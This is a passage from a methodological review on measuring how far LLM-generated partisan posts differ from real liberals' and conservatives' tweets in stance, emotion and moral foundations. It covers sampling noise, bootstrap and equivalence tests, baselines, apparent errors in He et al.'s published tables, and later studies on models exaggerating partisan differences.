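They advise using the approximation only if each sample has at least 400 observations and each label has an expected count of at least five. The value of 0.16 for 100 texts is therefore only a rough guide. The number of labels should include only those that occur. In a similar derivation for word frequencies, *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts* (2023) counts only the words expected to appear in the sample. If researchers compare whole sets of emotions and 200 different sets occur, the noise floor with 1,000 texts on each side is about 0.22.

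Sampling error matters most when the true distance is small, because the expected divergence is roughly the true divergence plus the amount due to chance. With 11 labels and a true distance of 0.10, the measured distance is typically about 0.11 with 1,000 texts on each side, but 0.19 with 100.

### Why emotions and moral foundations need resampling

The formula assumes that each text has exactly one label, independent of the labels of other texts. Emotions and moral foundations don't meet the one-label assumption, because a post may have several labels or none.

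The number of labels per post can raise or lower the noise floor. With 11 emotions, 1,000 posts a side and normalised shares, the typical chance distance is about 0.05 if every post carries exactly one emotion. It falls to about 0.034 if every post carries exactly two. If half of the posts carry one emotion and the rest carry none, it rises to about 0.071, because only 500 posts a side contribute labels.

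When the distance compares label prevalences, the average difference due to chance for each label doesn't depend on which labels occur together. But if anger and disgust usually appear in the same posts, a sample with too much of one will also have too much of the other, so the overall distance varies more from sample to sample. Resampling whole posts with their labels accounts for this without a new formula.

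Posts by one person are not independent either. Suppose that 50 users wrote 20 posts each, and that the correlation between posts by the same user is 0.2. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the equivalent number of independent posts:

1,000 / (1 + (20 − 1) × 0.2) = 208

If both collections are like this, the chance distance for 11 labels rises from 0.05 to about 0.11. Researchers should therefore resample users, keeping each user's posts together.

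### Measuring the noise floor

The most direct way to find the noise floor is to split one collection and compare the parts:

1. Take real posts by one side on one topic, and put the users in random order.
2. Assign users to two groups until the groups have about as many posts as the two collections in the main comparison.
3. Calculate the distance between the groups in exactly the same way as for the main comparison.
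4. Repeat this 1,000 times, and record the median and the value that only 5% of the splits exceed.

If there are too few posts for step 2, researchers can split the collection in half. This overstates the floor, because halving both samples raises the chance distance by about 40%.

A large distance between models and people can look much less serious when compared with the distance between two groups of people. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* reports a total variation distance of 0.49 between models and people, but two groups of human annotators differed by 0.45. With broader categories, the gap was wider, with a distance of 0.32 between models and people and 0.19 between the human groups. The distances between human groups reflect disagreement among annotators as well as chance.

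How researchers form the groups determines which kinds of variation the floor includes. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) drew ten random sets of 2,000 sentences from a collection of human speech and found similar grammar in all of them. Each set mixes places and periods, so the test can only show that 2,000 sentences are enough to limit sampling error. Comparing one region with another would test the paper's broader conclusion that the results are stable across places and periods.

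The model has a noise floor too. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) measured one by running 200 prompts again with a different random seed and comparing the pairs of answers. Changing the wording gives another noise floor, and its size depends on how much the wording changes. *Lost in Translation* (2026) machine-translated test items into another language and back, then measured how much the models' bias scores changed. The median change was smaller for German (0.002) than for Japanese (0.010), partly because the German translations more often returned the original text unchanged. Rerunning the same items did not change the scores, because the scoring involved no randomness.

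Floors of this kind don't cover larger choices, such as which model to use or how much information to give it about each person. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) simulated the survey answers of 85 people using 252 combinations of such choices. The match between the simulated and real distributions varied substantially, so a distance from one set-up may be a poor guide to another.

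### Bootstrap intervals and bias correction

The bootstrap estimates how much a distance would vary if researchers collected the data again. It treats the sample as a stand-in for the whole population and draws new samples from it:

1. Draw users at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original collection. Include all of a user's posts each time that user comes up.
2. For the model, draw prompt wordings with replacement, then draw generations for each chosen wording.
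3. Calculate the distance between the two new collections.
4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the distances.

Resampling the prompt wordings shows how much the result depends on them. He et al. wrote ten wordings for each type of prompt, enough for only a rough estimate. Researchers who care only about those ten can keep them fixed and resample the generations.

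Some published comparisons, including *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, report bootstrap intervals. For distances, however, the simple bootstrap interval is too high, because the original samples contain chance differences and resampling adds more. The interval will normally exclude zero even if the two sources are identical.

DeDeo, Hawkins and colleagues (2013), in *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows*, use this second dose of chance to estimate the first:

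corrected divergence = 2 × observed divergence − average bootstrap divergence

Suppose the observed divergence is 0.0125 and the bootstrap average is 0.0150. Resampling added 0.0025, so the original sampling probably added about the same amount. Subtracting that from the observed divergence gives a corrected divergence of 0.0100, and its square root is a distance of 0.10. The correction has to come before the square root. If the corrected divergence is below zero, the data show no difference beyond chance.

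DeDeo and colleagues recommend the bootstrap when there are at least as many observations as categories. The bootstrap doesn't work for KL divergence, because a resample can easily omit a rare label and make the result infinite.

Gentzkow and colleagues instead corrected their measure by comparing each speaker's phrases with the party patterns in everyone else's speech, so that a speaker's chance choices could not count as evidence of that speaker's party. When they assigned parties at random, the corrected measure stayed close to the value for no difference. Discarding rare phrases was much less effective and left a significant bias even after the researchers removed 99% of them.

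### Equal sample sizes

A model with fewer posts will look further from real text. Suppose two models are both at a true distance of 0.10 from a collection of 100,000 human posts with 11 exclusive labels. If the first model has 2,000 posts and the second has 200, their measured distances will be about 0.103 and 0.128. To compare them fairly, researchers can repeatedly draw 200 posts from the first model and average the divergences. Frequent refusals can also inflate a model's measured distance, because they often leave a smaller sample.

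The same imbalance affects comparisons with the partisan baseline. He and colleagues collected 323,600 liberal and 77,570 conservative tweets about mask mandates, but only 2,000 generations from each model. If each text had one of 11 labels, chance alone would give a distance of about 0.025 between a model and the liberals, but 0.004 between the two parties. This puts the model at a slight disadvantage, but it can't explain a large gap, because sampling error would raise a true distance of 0.20 only to about 0.202.

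### Permutation tests

A permutation test asks how often chance alone would produce a distance as large as the observed one. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* applies it to survey answers:

1. Calculate the difference between the human and model answers.
2. Put all the answers in one pile.
3. Deal them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and calculate the difference again.
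4. Repeat this many times. The *p*-value is the share of random deals that give a difference at least as large as the real one.

The researchers tested GPT-3.5 on 498 contentious questions, steering it towards groups defined by characteristics such as age, race and income. For every group, they could rule out identical distributions on at least 75% of the questions.

To test the difference between liberals' and conservatives' posts, researchers should randomly reassign whole users to parties, as Gentzkow and colleagues did with speakers. Shuffling individual posts would spread each user's habits across both parties and make chance differences look smaller than they are. Comparing people with a model is harder because a prompt wording with 200 generations isn't interchangeable with a user who wrote seven posts. A bootstrap that resamples users and prompt wordings separately suits that comparison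 better.

### Why large samples reject every model

No model matches real discourse exactly, so a test for any difference will detect one if the samples are large enough. With 11 exclusive labels and the usual 5% significance level, the smallest significant Jensen-Shannon distance is about 0.068 for 1,000 texts a side and 0.0068 for 100,000. For a single emotion, 100,000 independent posts a side are enough to detect a difference of less than half a percentage point. Generating more text is easy, so anyone can get a model rejected by using larger samples.

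With small samples, by contrast, a test can miss a real difference. In simulations by Karasan and Hekimoğlu with 200 observations in each sample, the Jensen-Shannon test had a power of 27%, meaning it missed a real difference 73% of the time. A non-significant result from such a test is poor evidence that a model matches people.

Researchers use an equivalence test to decide whether the difference is small enough to ignore. They choose a tolerance before seeing the results and start by assuming that the difference exceeds it. They reject that assumption only if a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the tolerance, which gives a test at the 5% level.

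Suppose that 60% of 100,000 real posts are angry, compared with 58% of a model's posts, and that the tolerance is five percentage points:

| Model posts | 90% interval for the difference | Significance test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −7.7 to +3.7 points | No difference found | Equivalence not shown |
| 10,000 | −2.9 to −1.1 points | Different | Equivalent |

A significance test on 200 posts seems to favour the model because it finds no significant difference, but the true difference could be more than seven points. With 10,000 posts, the model's text certainly differs from the real discourse, but the difference is small enough to accept.

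For a distance, only the upper limit of the interval matters. Sampling error inflates distances, so without a bias correction the test is stricter than intended, which is the safer direction. Classifier errors can make the test too lenient by shrinking real differences. Setting the tolerance as a fraction of the partisan baseline, such as a quarter, reduces this problem if the same classifier was used to measure both the baseline and the model's distance. Researchers should write the fraction down in advance, because almost any model can pass if the tolerance is generous enough.

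### Choosing a yardstick

**A uniform distribution.** A model that knows nothing about a group might spread its answers evenly across the options. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, used this as an upper yardstick for predicted survey answers, and the distance between resampled groups of people as a lower one. Here are some of their average Wasserstein distances. The last column shows how far each lies along the range from human resampling to uniform answers:

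| Source of the answers | Distance | Position in the range |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled people | 0.031 | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B, fine-tuned on surveys | 0.094 | 43% |
| Llama 3 70B, question-and-answer prompt | 0.138 | 73% |
| Uniform answers | 0.178 | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B, third-person prompt | 0.209 | 121% |

A model can do worse than a uniform distribution, as the last row shows, although Suh and colleagues call the uniform result an upper bound. The uniform distribution is also easier to beat on some topics than others. Its total variation distance from real stance shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 is 0.27, but its distance from shares of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 is 0.02, which hardly any model would beat. For emotions, a uniform distribution has no obvious meaning when a post can carry several or none.

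One baseline is the distance between posts from the same party at different times or on different platforms. Conservatives write differently on Reddit than on X, and wrote differently in 2021 than in 2020. If two collections of conservative posts are 0.10 apart and a model is 0.11 from one of them, the model is only slightly further from that collection than the other conservative posts are. This baseline is particularly useful when a model can't match the platform or period exactly.

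**The partisan baseline.** He et al. compared each model's distance from a party with the distance between the two parties, and suggested that a model further away than that could be considered insufficiently aligned. This baseline is easy to understand and uses the same topic, labels and formula as the main comparison, but it is more lenient where the parties differ more. If liberals and conservatives express similar emotions on a topic, the baseline may be close to the noise floor and almost every model will fail, whereas a mediocre imitation can pass on a highly divisive topic.

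The baseline also changes over time. Gentzkow and colleagues estimate that a listener could correctly guess a member of Congress's party from a one-minute speech 54% of the time in 1873–75, 57% in 1989–90 and 73% in 2007–09. A model at a fixed distance from one party could therefore fail against an older baseline and pass against a newer one.

Comparing model text with the opposing party's text checks the direction of steering, which the partisan baseline can't do. If a model is steered to write as a conservative, its text should be closer to that of real conservatives than to that of real liberals. This check is easy to pass, though, because the text can be closer to the intended party's and still be far from both.

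### Whether a model far from both parties is politically misaligned

He and colleagues found that nearly all the models they tested were further from each party than the parties were from each other. The same pattern would appear if a model wrote in a calmer, more cheerful register than people do on social media, whichever side it was imitating, so the larger distances may not reflect political differences.

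Here is an invented example with the prevalences of two emotions:

| | Anger | Optimism |
|---|---|---|
| Real liberals | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Real conservatives | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Model steered as liberal | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Model steered as conservative | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The mean absolute difference between the parties is 0.10, but each steered model is 0.30 from the party it imitates, so both fail badly by the partisan baseline. Real conservatives are ten points angrier and ten points less optimistic than real liberals, and the models reproduce both gaps exactly. Their only error is 30 points too little anger and 30 points too much optimism for both parties.

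Comparing the model with the opposing party makes the result more misleading in this example. The model steered as a conservative is 0.20 from liberals and 0.30 from conservatives, so it appears to lean liberal, but only because real liberals are calmer than real conservatives and the model is calmer than both. Conservative steering also brings the model closer to both parties than liberal steering does, because it makes the writing angrier.

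The COVID-19 results from He and colleagues look similar. Default and liberal-steered models wrote with less anger and more optimism than people on either side. Conservative steering moved most models closer to both parties, but the models still stayed closer to liberals. If liberals' tweets were calmer than conservatives', a shared difference in register could explain all of this, but we can't tell from the distances alone whether it does. The researchers' narrower conclusion, that the models don't reproduce either group's emotional tone, holds either way.

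Researchers can test the register explanation by comparing the model with people on a non-political topic, such as films or the weather. If the model's posts on that topic also have too little anger, politics is probably not the cause. A second test is to compare ordinary conservatives' posts with conservative text in a more formal register, such as politicians' statements. If these two kinds of text are also further apart than the two parties are, a large distance doesn't imply different politics.

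The most direct test is to compare the gaps between the parties, label by label:

(model as conservative − model as liberal) compared with (real conservatives − real liberals)

Any difference in register that affects both steered versions equally cancels out. If the model's gap is too small, the model isn't distinguishing the parties enough, and if the gap is too large, the model is exaggerating their differences. This test needs more data because it combines the sampling error of four collections. With 1,000 independent posts in each and a prevalence near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about six percentage points, which is too wide to measure a ten-point partisan gap well. Halving the margin takes 4,000 posts in each collection.

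## What the published comparisons found, and how far their numbers can be trusted

He et al. have tested language models against real partisan tweets twice. In 2023, they trained one small model on tweets from both parties and checked whether its posts came closer to real ones. In 2024, they compared 36 models without extra training. The 2023 tables contain errors that change which conclusions they support, and the 2024 scores are hard to interpret because of how the researchers calculated them.

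### Training one model on both parties' tweets

In the 2023 study, researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open model from Meta, on tweets by liberals and conservatives, with instructions that let a single model write for either side. The model then wrote 100 posts on each issue in each of ten runs with different random seeds, for a total of 1,000 posts per issue. The original model served as the comparison.

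The real text consisted of tweets on five COVID-19 issues and five abortion issues, plus 2,050 tweets by members of Congress on six topics. For each issue and party, the researchers reported KL(model‖real). Averaging their figures over issues and parties gives:

| Labels and real tweets | Original model | Fine-tuned model | Comparisons that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance, COVID-19 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 9 of 10 |
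| Stance, abortion | 0.20 | 0.32 | 2 of 10 |
| Stance, Congress | 0.37 | 0.46 | 4 of 12 |
| Emotions, abortion | 1.83 | 0.45 | 10 of 10 |
| Emotions, Congress | 0.99 | 0.39 | 9 of 10 |
| Moral foundations, COVID-19 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 10 of 10 |
| Moral foundations, Congress | 1.81 | 0.78 | 12 of 12 |

The tables have no emotion results for COVID-19 and no moral-foundation results for abortion. The averages for emotions in Congress leave out terrorism because the printed figures for that topic probably result from a copying error.

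Fine-tuning brought the emotions and moral foundations in the model's text much closer to those in the real tweets, but it improved stance only on COVID-19. On religion and abortion, the original model's stances for conservatives matched the real ones almost perfectly, with a KL divergence of 0.01, but the divergence rose to 0.43 after fine-tuning.

One possible reason is that the training tweets ended in April 2020, before the abortion tweets of 2022. An angry tone carries over from one issue to another more easily than a position does.

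### Scoring which party uses each label more

The researchers also checked whether the model's text had the right party ahead on each label. If real conservatives express anger more often than real liberals, the model's conservative posts should be angrier than its liberal ones. The size of the gap doesn't matter:

direction score = labels with the correct party ahead / all labels

This score and a distance can disagree completely. Here is an invented example with two models:

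| | Support | Oppose | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real liberals | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Real conservatives | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Model G as liberal | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Model G as conservative | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Model H as liberal | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Model H as conservative | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

Model G has the wrong party ahead on every stance, so its direction score is 0, but its KL divergence from each party is only about 0.04 because the gaps it shows between the parties are small. Model H has the right party ahead on every stance and gets a perfect direction score of 1. Its KL divergence is higher, at 0.24 from liberals and 0.39 from conservatives, because it exaggerates the gaps, turning a 20-point gap in opposition into an 85-point gap.

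A model that caricatures both parties can therefore get full marks for direction. Researchers can catch this with a slope that also takes account of size. If a gap is the liberal share minus the conservative share, then

gap slope = Σ (model gap × real gap) / Σ (real gap)²

A slope of 1 means the model's party differences are the right size overall. A slope between 0 and 1 means they are too small, a slope above 1 means they are too large, and a negative slope means they are mostly reversed. Model G's slope is −0.2, and model H's is 4.25.

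The direction score also gives a trivial gap as much weight as a large one, even though chance can reverse a small gap in a small sample of real tweets. The congressional collection averages about 170 tweets per party and topic. If 11.5% of one party's tweets and 8.5% of the other's truly carry a label, samples of that size will reverse the order nearly one time in five, and a model that matched the true rates would then lose marks.

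### Errors in the 2023 tables

With three stances, the direction score can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. The stance scores for abortion and Congress fit this, but all five COVID-19 rows contain other values, such as 0.50, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90. Four of those five rows exactly match the moral-foundation scores for the same issues. Ten moral labels give scores in tenths, so the researchers probably pasted moral-foundation results into the stance table. Averaging the stance score over the ten random seeds could also produce such values, but it would not explain the exact matches.

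The emotion scores have the same problem. With eleven emotions, each score should be a multiple of 1/11, such as 0.45, 0.55 or 0.64, but five of the eleven rows contain other values. Four of those rows, on guns, immigration, LGBTQ rights and terrorism, are identical to the moral-foundation rows for the same topics. The fifth, on bodily autonomy, is identical to a stance row.

At least one row of KL values also looks misplaced. The values for emotions in tweets about terrorism are 0.26, 0.29, 0.44 and 0.21, the same as the stance values for LGBTQ rights. According to the text, the original model did better on emotions for the Affordable Care Act, but in the table the fine-tuned model is closer for both parties. The text and tables may come from different rounds of analysis.

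The 2024 paper does not correct these figures, because it uses different models and a different measure. The 2023 appendix does chart the stance distributions for COVID-19, so a careful reader could recalculate those direction scores. Without the impossible rows, the direction scores come to:

| Labels | Topics left | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | 11 | 28 of 33 correct | 26 of 33 correct |
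| Emotions | 6 | 42 of 66 correct | 42 of 66 correct |
| Moral foundations | 11 | 60 of 110 correct | 81 of 110 correct |

The improvement on moral foundations remains, and it is large. The original model was right slightly more than half the time, and the fine-tuned model was right about three-quarters of the time.

Fine-tuning did not change the number of correct directions for emotions, but the average KL divergence on the same six topics fell from 1.56 to 0.46. The model may have picked up the general tone of political tweets without getting better at reproducing which party expresses which emotion. This reading is tentative because only six topics remain, but it is a good reason not to treat the drop in KL divergence as evidence that the model understood partisan feelings.

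### Whether a small sample explains the largest values

Two of the KL values for moral foundations in Congress are above 3, both for the original model (3.51 for liberals on abortion and 3.46 for conservatives on LGBTQ rights). Random variation between samples can't explain values this large. With ten labels, 170 real tweets and 1,000 model posts, it would add only about 0.03 if each text carried one label.

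A small sample can still contribute to a high KL divergence by leaving some labels empty or nearly empty, because the result then depends on the small number used in place of zero. Suppose one label is absent from the real tweets and the model's other labels are in the right proportions. To reach a KL divergence of 3.5, the model must give the absent label about 70% of its label assignments if half a tweet replaces the zero, but only 17% if the replacement is 10⁻¹⁰.

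The original model's text must also contribute, because the fine-tuned model was compared with the same real tweets and had values of only 0.53 and 1.56. The original model probably used moral language that members of Congress seldom used on those topics. The ranking of the two models is therefore believable, but the size of the difference is not, so these values don't establish that the original model was almost seven times further from liberals' abortion tweets.

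### Comparing 36 models

The 2024 study covered 24 base models and 12 instruction-tuned ones, from OPT with 125 million parameters to GPT-3.5. Of the 50 topics He and colleagues identified, 46 had at least 1,000 tweets from each party. Each model wrote 2,000 posts on each of these topics, and the researchers averaged its alignment score (one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance) across them.

With default prompts, nearly every model scored below the partisan baseline for emotions, and the results for moral foundations were similar. GPT-3.5 did worse than some of the base models. Every model was closer to liberals on COVID-19, by a statistically significant margin, but the models showed no significant lean on abortion.

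He et al. suggest that liberal posts about COVID-19 dominated the models' training data, while the long debate over abortion produced more balanced data. They didn't examine the training data, so this is only a hypothesis, and the difference in register discussed earlier could also explain the models' liberal lean on COVID-19.

Steering had little effect on the base models. Of the 12 instruction-tuned models, 8 moved closer to the intended party's emotions on COVID-19. Steering these eight towards either party improved their alignment with both, and conservative steering improved it more. But almost all the models stayed below the baseline, and GPT-3.5 remained the furthest from both parties. The models' lean towards liberals on COVID-19 hardly changed.

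The researchers offer two explanations for the benefit of conservative steering. The first is that words such as "liberal" and "conservative" may prompt a model to write in a more political style. The second is that conservative steering spread the labels more evenly and shifted them towards negative emotions, which brought them closer to both parties' tweets. A prompt that asks for a partisan tweet without naming a party would help to separate these explanations. If it worked as well as conservative steering, the improvement would depend little on the prompt being conservative.

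Several features of the study make the scores less certain than they look:

- Two problems covered earlier apply here: the researchers may have averaged classifier scores only over tweets with a label, and weighting emotions by similarity tends to push the alignment scores upwards.
- He and colleagues chart the emotion scores on axes that run from about 0.7 to 1 for COVID-19 and 0.6 to 1 for abortion, so small differences decide the rankings.
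- Some tweets count under several topics, so a significance test that treats the topics as independent will find differences too easily.
- All 36 models faced the same human tweets. If those tweets were unusual, every comparison would be off in the same way, so the agreement among models is weaker evidence than it seems.

Comparing individual labels is more informative. For mask mandates, the researchers charted GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7b-chat beside both parties. With default prompts and liberal steering, the models expressed much less anger and disgust than people, and much more optimism. They also expressed more care and loyalty, and less harm and subversion.

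These charts depend on the same classifiers and averaging as the scores, but Pagan and colleagues found something similar when they used a word-list program with 194 categories to compare nine models' replies with real ones. Positive emotion, affection and optimism were among the categories that differed most consistently. Some of the models that were hardest to detect differed from real replies in the most categories, so text that passes as human can still have the wrong tone.

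### Splitting a distance by label

Researchers can find out which labels produce a distance. Jensen-Shannon divergence is a sum with one term per label:

contribution of *i* = ½ × (*pᵢ* log₂(*pᵢ* / *mᵢ*) + *qᵢ* log₂(*qᵢ* / *mᵢ*))

Here *pᵢ* is the real share, *qᵢ* is the model's share and *mᵢ* is their midpoint. The contributions are never negative and add up to the divergence, so the divergence has to be split before taking the square root that gives the distance.

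This invented example has the same pattern as the mask tweets, with too little anger and too much optimism:

| | Real share | Model share | Signed gap | Part of Jensen-Shannon divergence | Part of total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.40 | 0.15 | −0.25 | 26% | 31% |
| Disgust | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.15 | 11% | 19% |
| Fear | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Optimism | 0.10 | 0.50 | +0.40 | 63% | 50% |

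The divergence is 0.17 and the distance is 0.41. Optimism accounts for most of the divergence, partly because it is the rarest emotion in the real text. It accounts for 50% of the total variation because it is the only emotion whose share rises, and since the shares sum to one, its rise must equal the combined fall of the others.

The terms of KL(model‖real) can be negative, which makes them awkward to read as parts of a whole. Adding *pᵢ* − *qᵢ* to each term removes the negative values without changing the total:

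contribution of *i* = *qᵢ* ln(*qᵢ* / *pᵢ*) + *pᵢ* − *qᵢ*

The split needs the original shares, because similarity weighting blends several emotions into each number. The weighted term for anger, for example, also contains some disgust and optimism.

The signed gap is the most useful column because it shows the direction of the error. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) is a good example of how to report it, although it compares models with human annotators, not one collection of posts with another. It gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence and a signed difference for each emotion, which is positive when the model assigns that emotion too often. For multi-label data, the gaps should be differences in prevalence rather than in normalised shares.

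Signed gaps can also show both an error in general tone and an error in the difference between parties. If a model's liberal posts score 30 points too low on anger and its conservative posts score 10 points too low, the model understates anger by 20 points on average and overstates conservatives' anger relative to liberals' by 20 points.

### Newer models and exaggerated differences

GPT-3.5 was the most capable model in the 2024 study, and developers have released several generations since. A later study with a similar aim, *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, used six models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3, to imitate 1,186 real X users during the 2024 presidential election. Each model replied to the same tweets as the user it was imitating, which removes many differences in topic and date.

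The models received either a score for the user's political leaning or the user's biography and 30 past tweets. When DeepSeek had only the score, about 45% of its replies for Republican users supported the Republican side. With the biography and tweets, this rose to 95%. But the extra information also made the model more partisan for politically neutral users, and the share of neutral replies for them fell from 71% to 13%.

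The models also overused symbols of party identity. About 13% of the real tweets contained an emoji and 4% a hashtag, but both figures were above 49% for Mistral's replies. Hashtags such as #MAGA appeared up to 10 to 15 times as often in DeepSeek's text as in real tweets. The study found more exaggeration for right-leaning users than for left-leaning ones.

Its measure of "ideological consistency" has the same weakness as the direction score. Each reply scores 1 if it supports the user's side, 0.5 if it is neutral and 0 if it supports the other side. If a real Republican's replies are 50% Republican, 40% neutral and 10% Democratic, they average 0.70. A model whose replies are 95% Republican and 5% neutral would average 0.98. The higher score is a fault, because the target is 0.70. The researchers avoid this problem by comparing the models with people and treating values near 1 as caricature.

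Several studies that use ratings, questionnaires or simulated networks also suggest that getting the direction right is easier than getting the size right:

- *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) measured how much more people trust headlines that favour their own side. GPT 5.2 reproduced 0.86 of the human gap. Google's Gemma had the right order but a smaller gap, and Meta's Llama had no such pattern.
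- *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) had models predict the average positions of each party's supporters. They put the parties further apart than the supporters' own answers did, and exaggerated more than people who made the same predictions. For moral foundations, the exaggeration was inconsistent.
- In *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (2026), larger models separated Democrats and Republicans more strongly, but this did not necessarily bring the networks closer to survey data.
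- Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, showed simulated Spaniards the same posts under the names of different party leaders. The effects of the names matched the sign of all twelve differences in pooled opinion surveys. The two scales were not comparable, so the study could not test the size of the differences. The match weakened among right-wing respondents from 2025, after the model's knowledge cutoff of June 2024.

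Errors also remain uneven between the parties. Münker (2025), in *Political Bias in LLMs*, gave political personas to open models and had them answer a moral-foundations questionnaire. The models' answers correlated only weakly with human data, and they matched particularly poorly for conservatives.

Newer models are easier to steer than those in the 2024 study, particularly with examples of a user's own posts. This has made exaggeration more common, although GPT 5.2 and Gemma still understated the partisan gap in the headline study. The association between conservatives and negative emotions has also persisted. In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026), conservative posts by AI agents contained more anger and disgust, and liberal posts contained more joy. That analysis compared the agents only with one another, so it can't show whether the difference was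 too large.

None of these later studies repeats the full 2024 test, which measured emotions and moral foundations in both parties' real posts and in model text steered towards each party. The claim that models are further from each party than the parties are from each other is therefore a finding about older models. It may also be true of newer models, but the 2024 scores are not enough to show that.

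### Comparisons that don't label the posts

Some researchers avoid stance and emotion classifiers by comparing wording directly. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) counted two-word phrases typical of each party in Congress. It measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between model text and each party's remarks, then subtracted one divergence from the other. Chatbots used more Democratic phrases than Republican ones.

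To check the method, the study also counted these phrases in a million news articles. The balance of Democratic and Republican phrases correlated at 0.80 with independent ratings of 48 outlets' political leanings. This is good evidence that the phrases reflect political lean in news writing, but weaker evidence that they do so in chatbot answers, which resemble neither news articles nor speeches. A model could be closer to Democrats simply because its usual style contains more of their phrases.

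Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, looked at how eight models represent words internally. They measured how the relationships between concepts changed when a model switched from a conservative to a liberal persona, and compared these changes with the differences between systems trained separately on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. The average correlation was 0.64.

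The models' changes correlated more strongly with one another, at 0.84, so the partisan divide they have in common only partly matches the one in real partisan text. A correlation also stays the same if every difference doubles, so this result can't rule out that the models exaggerate the divide.

Another approach is to give a model real partisan text and measure how well it predicts each word. Lerner and Yvon (2026) did this in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, using ten models and texts in 37 languages. In one analysis, they ranked five party families by how well each model predicted their manifestos in ten languages. If a model predicted every family equally well, each would score 2 out of 4. Social democrats scored between 3.0 and 3.3, and nationalist and radical-right parties scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

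This method needs no classifier and no generated posts, but the average surprise is a cross-entropy, so it includes the entropy of the party's text as well as the model's divergence from it. A party with more varied language has a higher entropy, so its text will have a higher average surprise even if the model represents every party equally well. Unusual names and rare topics can also raise the average. Lerner and Yvon matched the parties' texts for length, but that doesn't make their language equally predictable. The results show that models predict some parties' words less well, but not whether they would get those parties' positions or emotions wrong.
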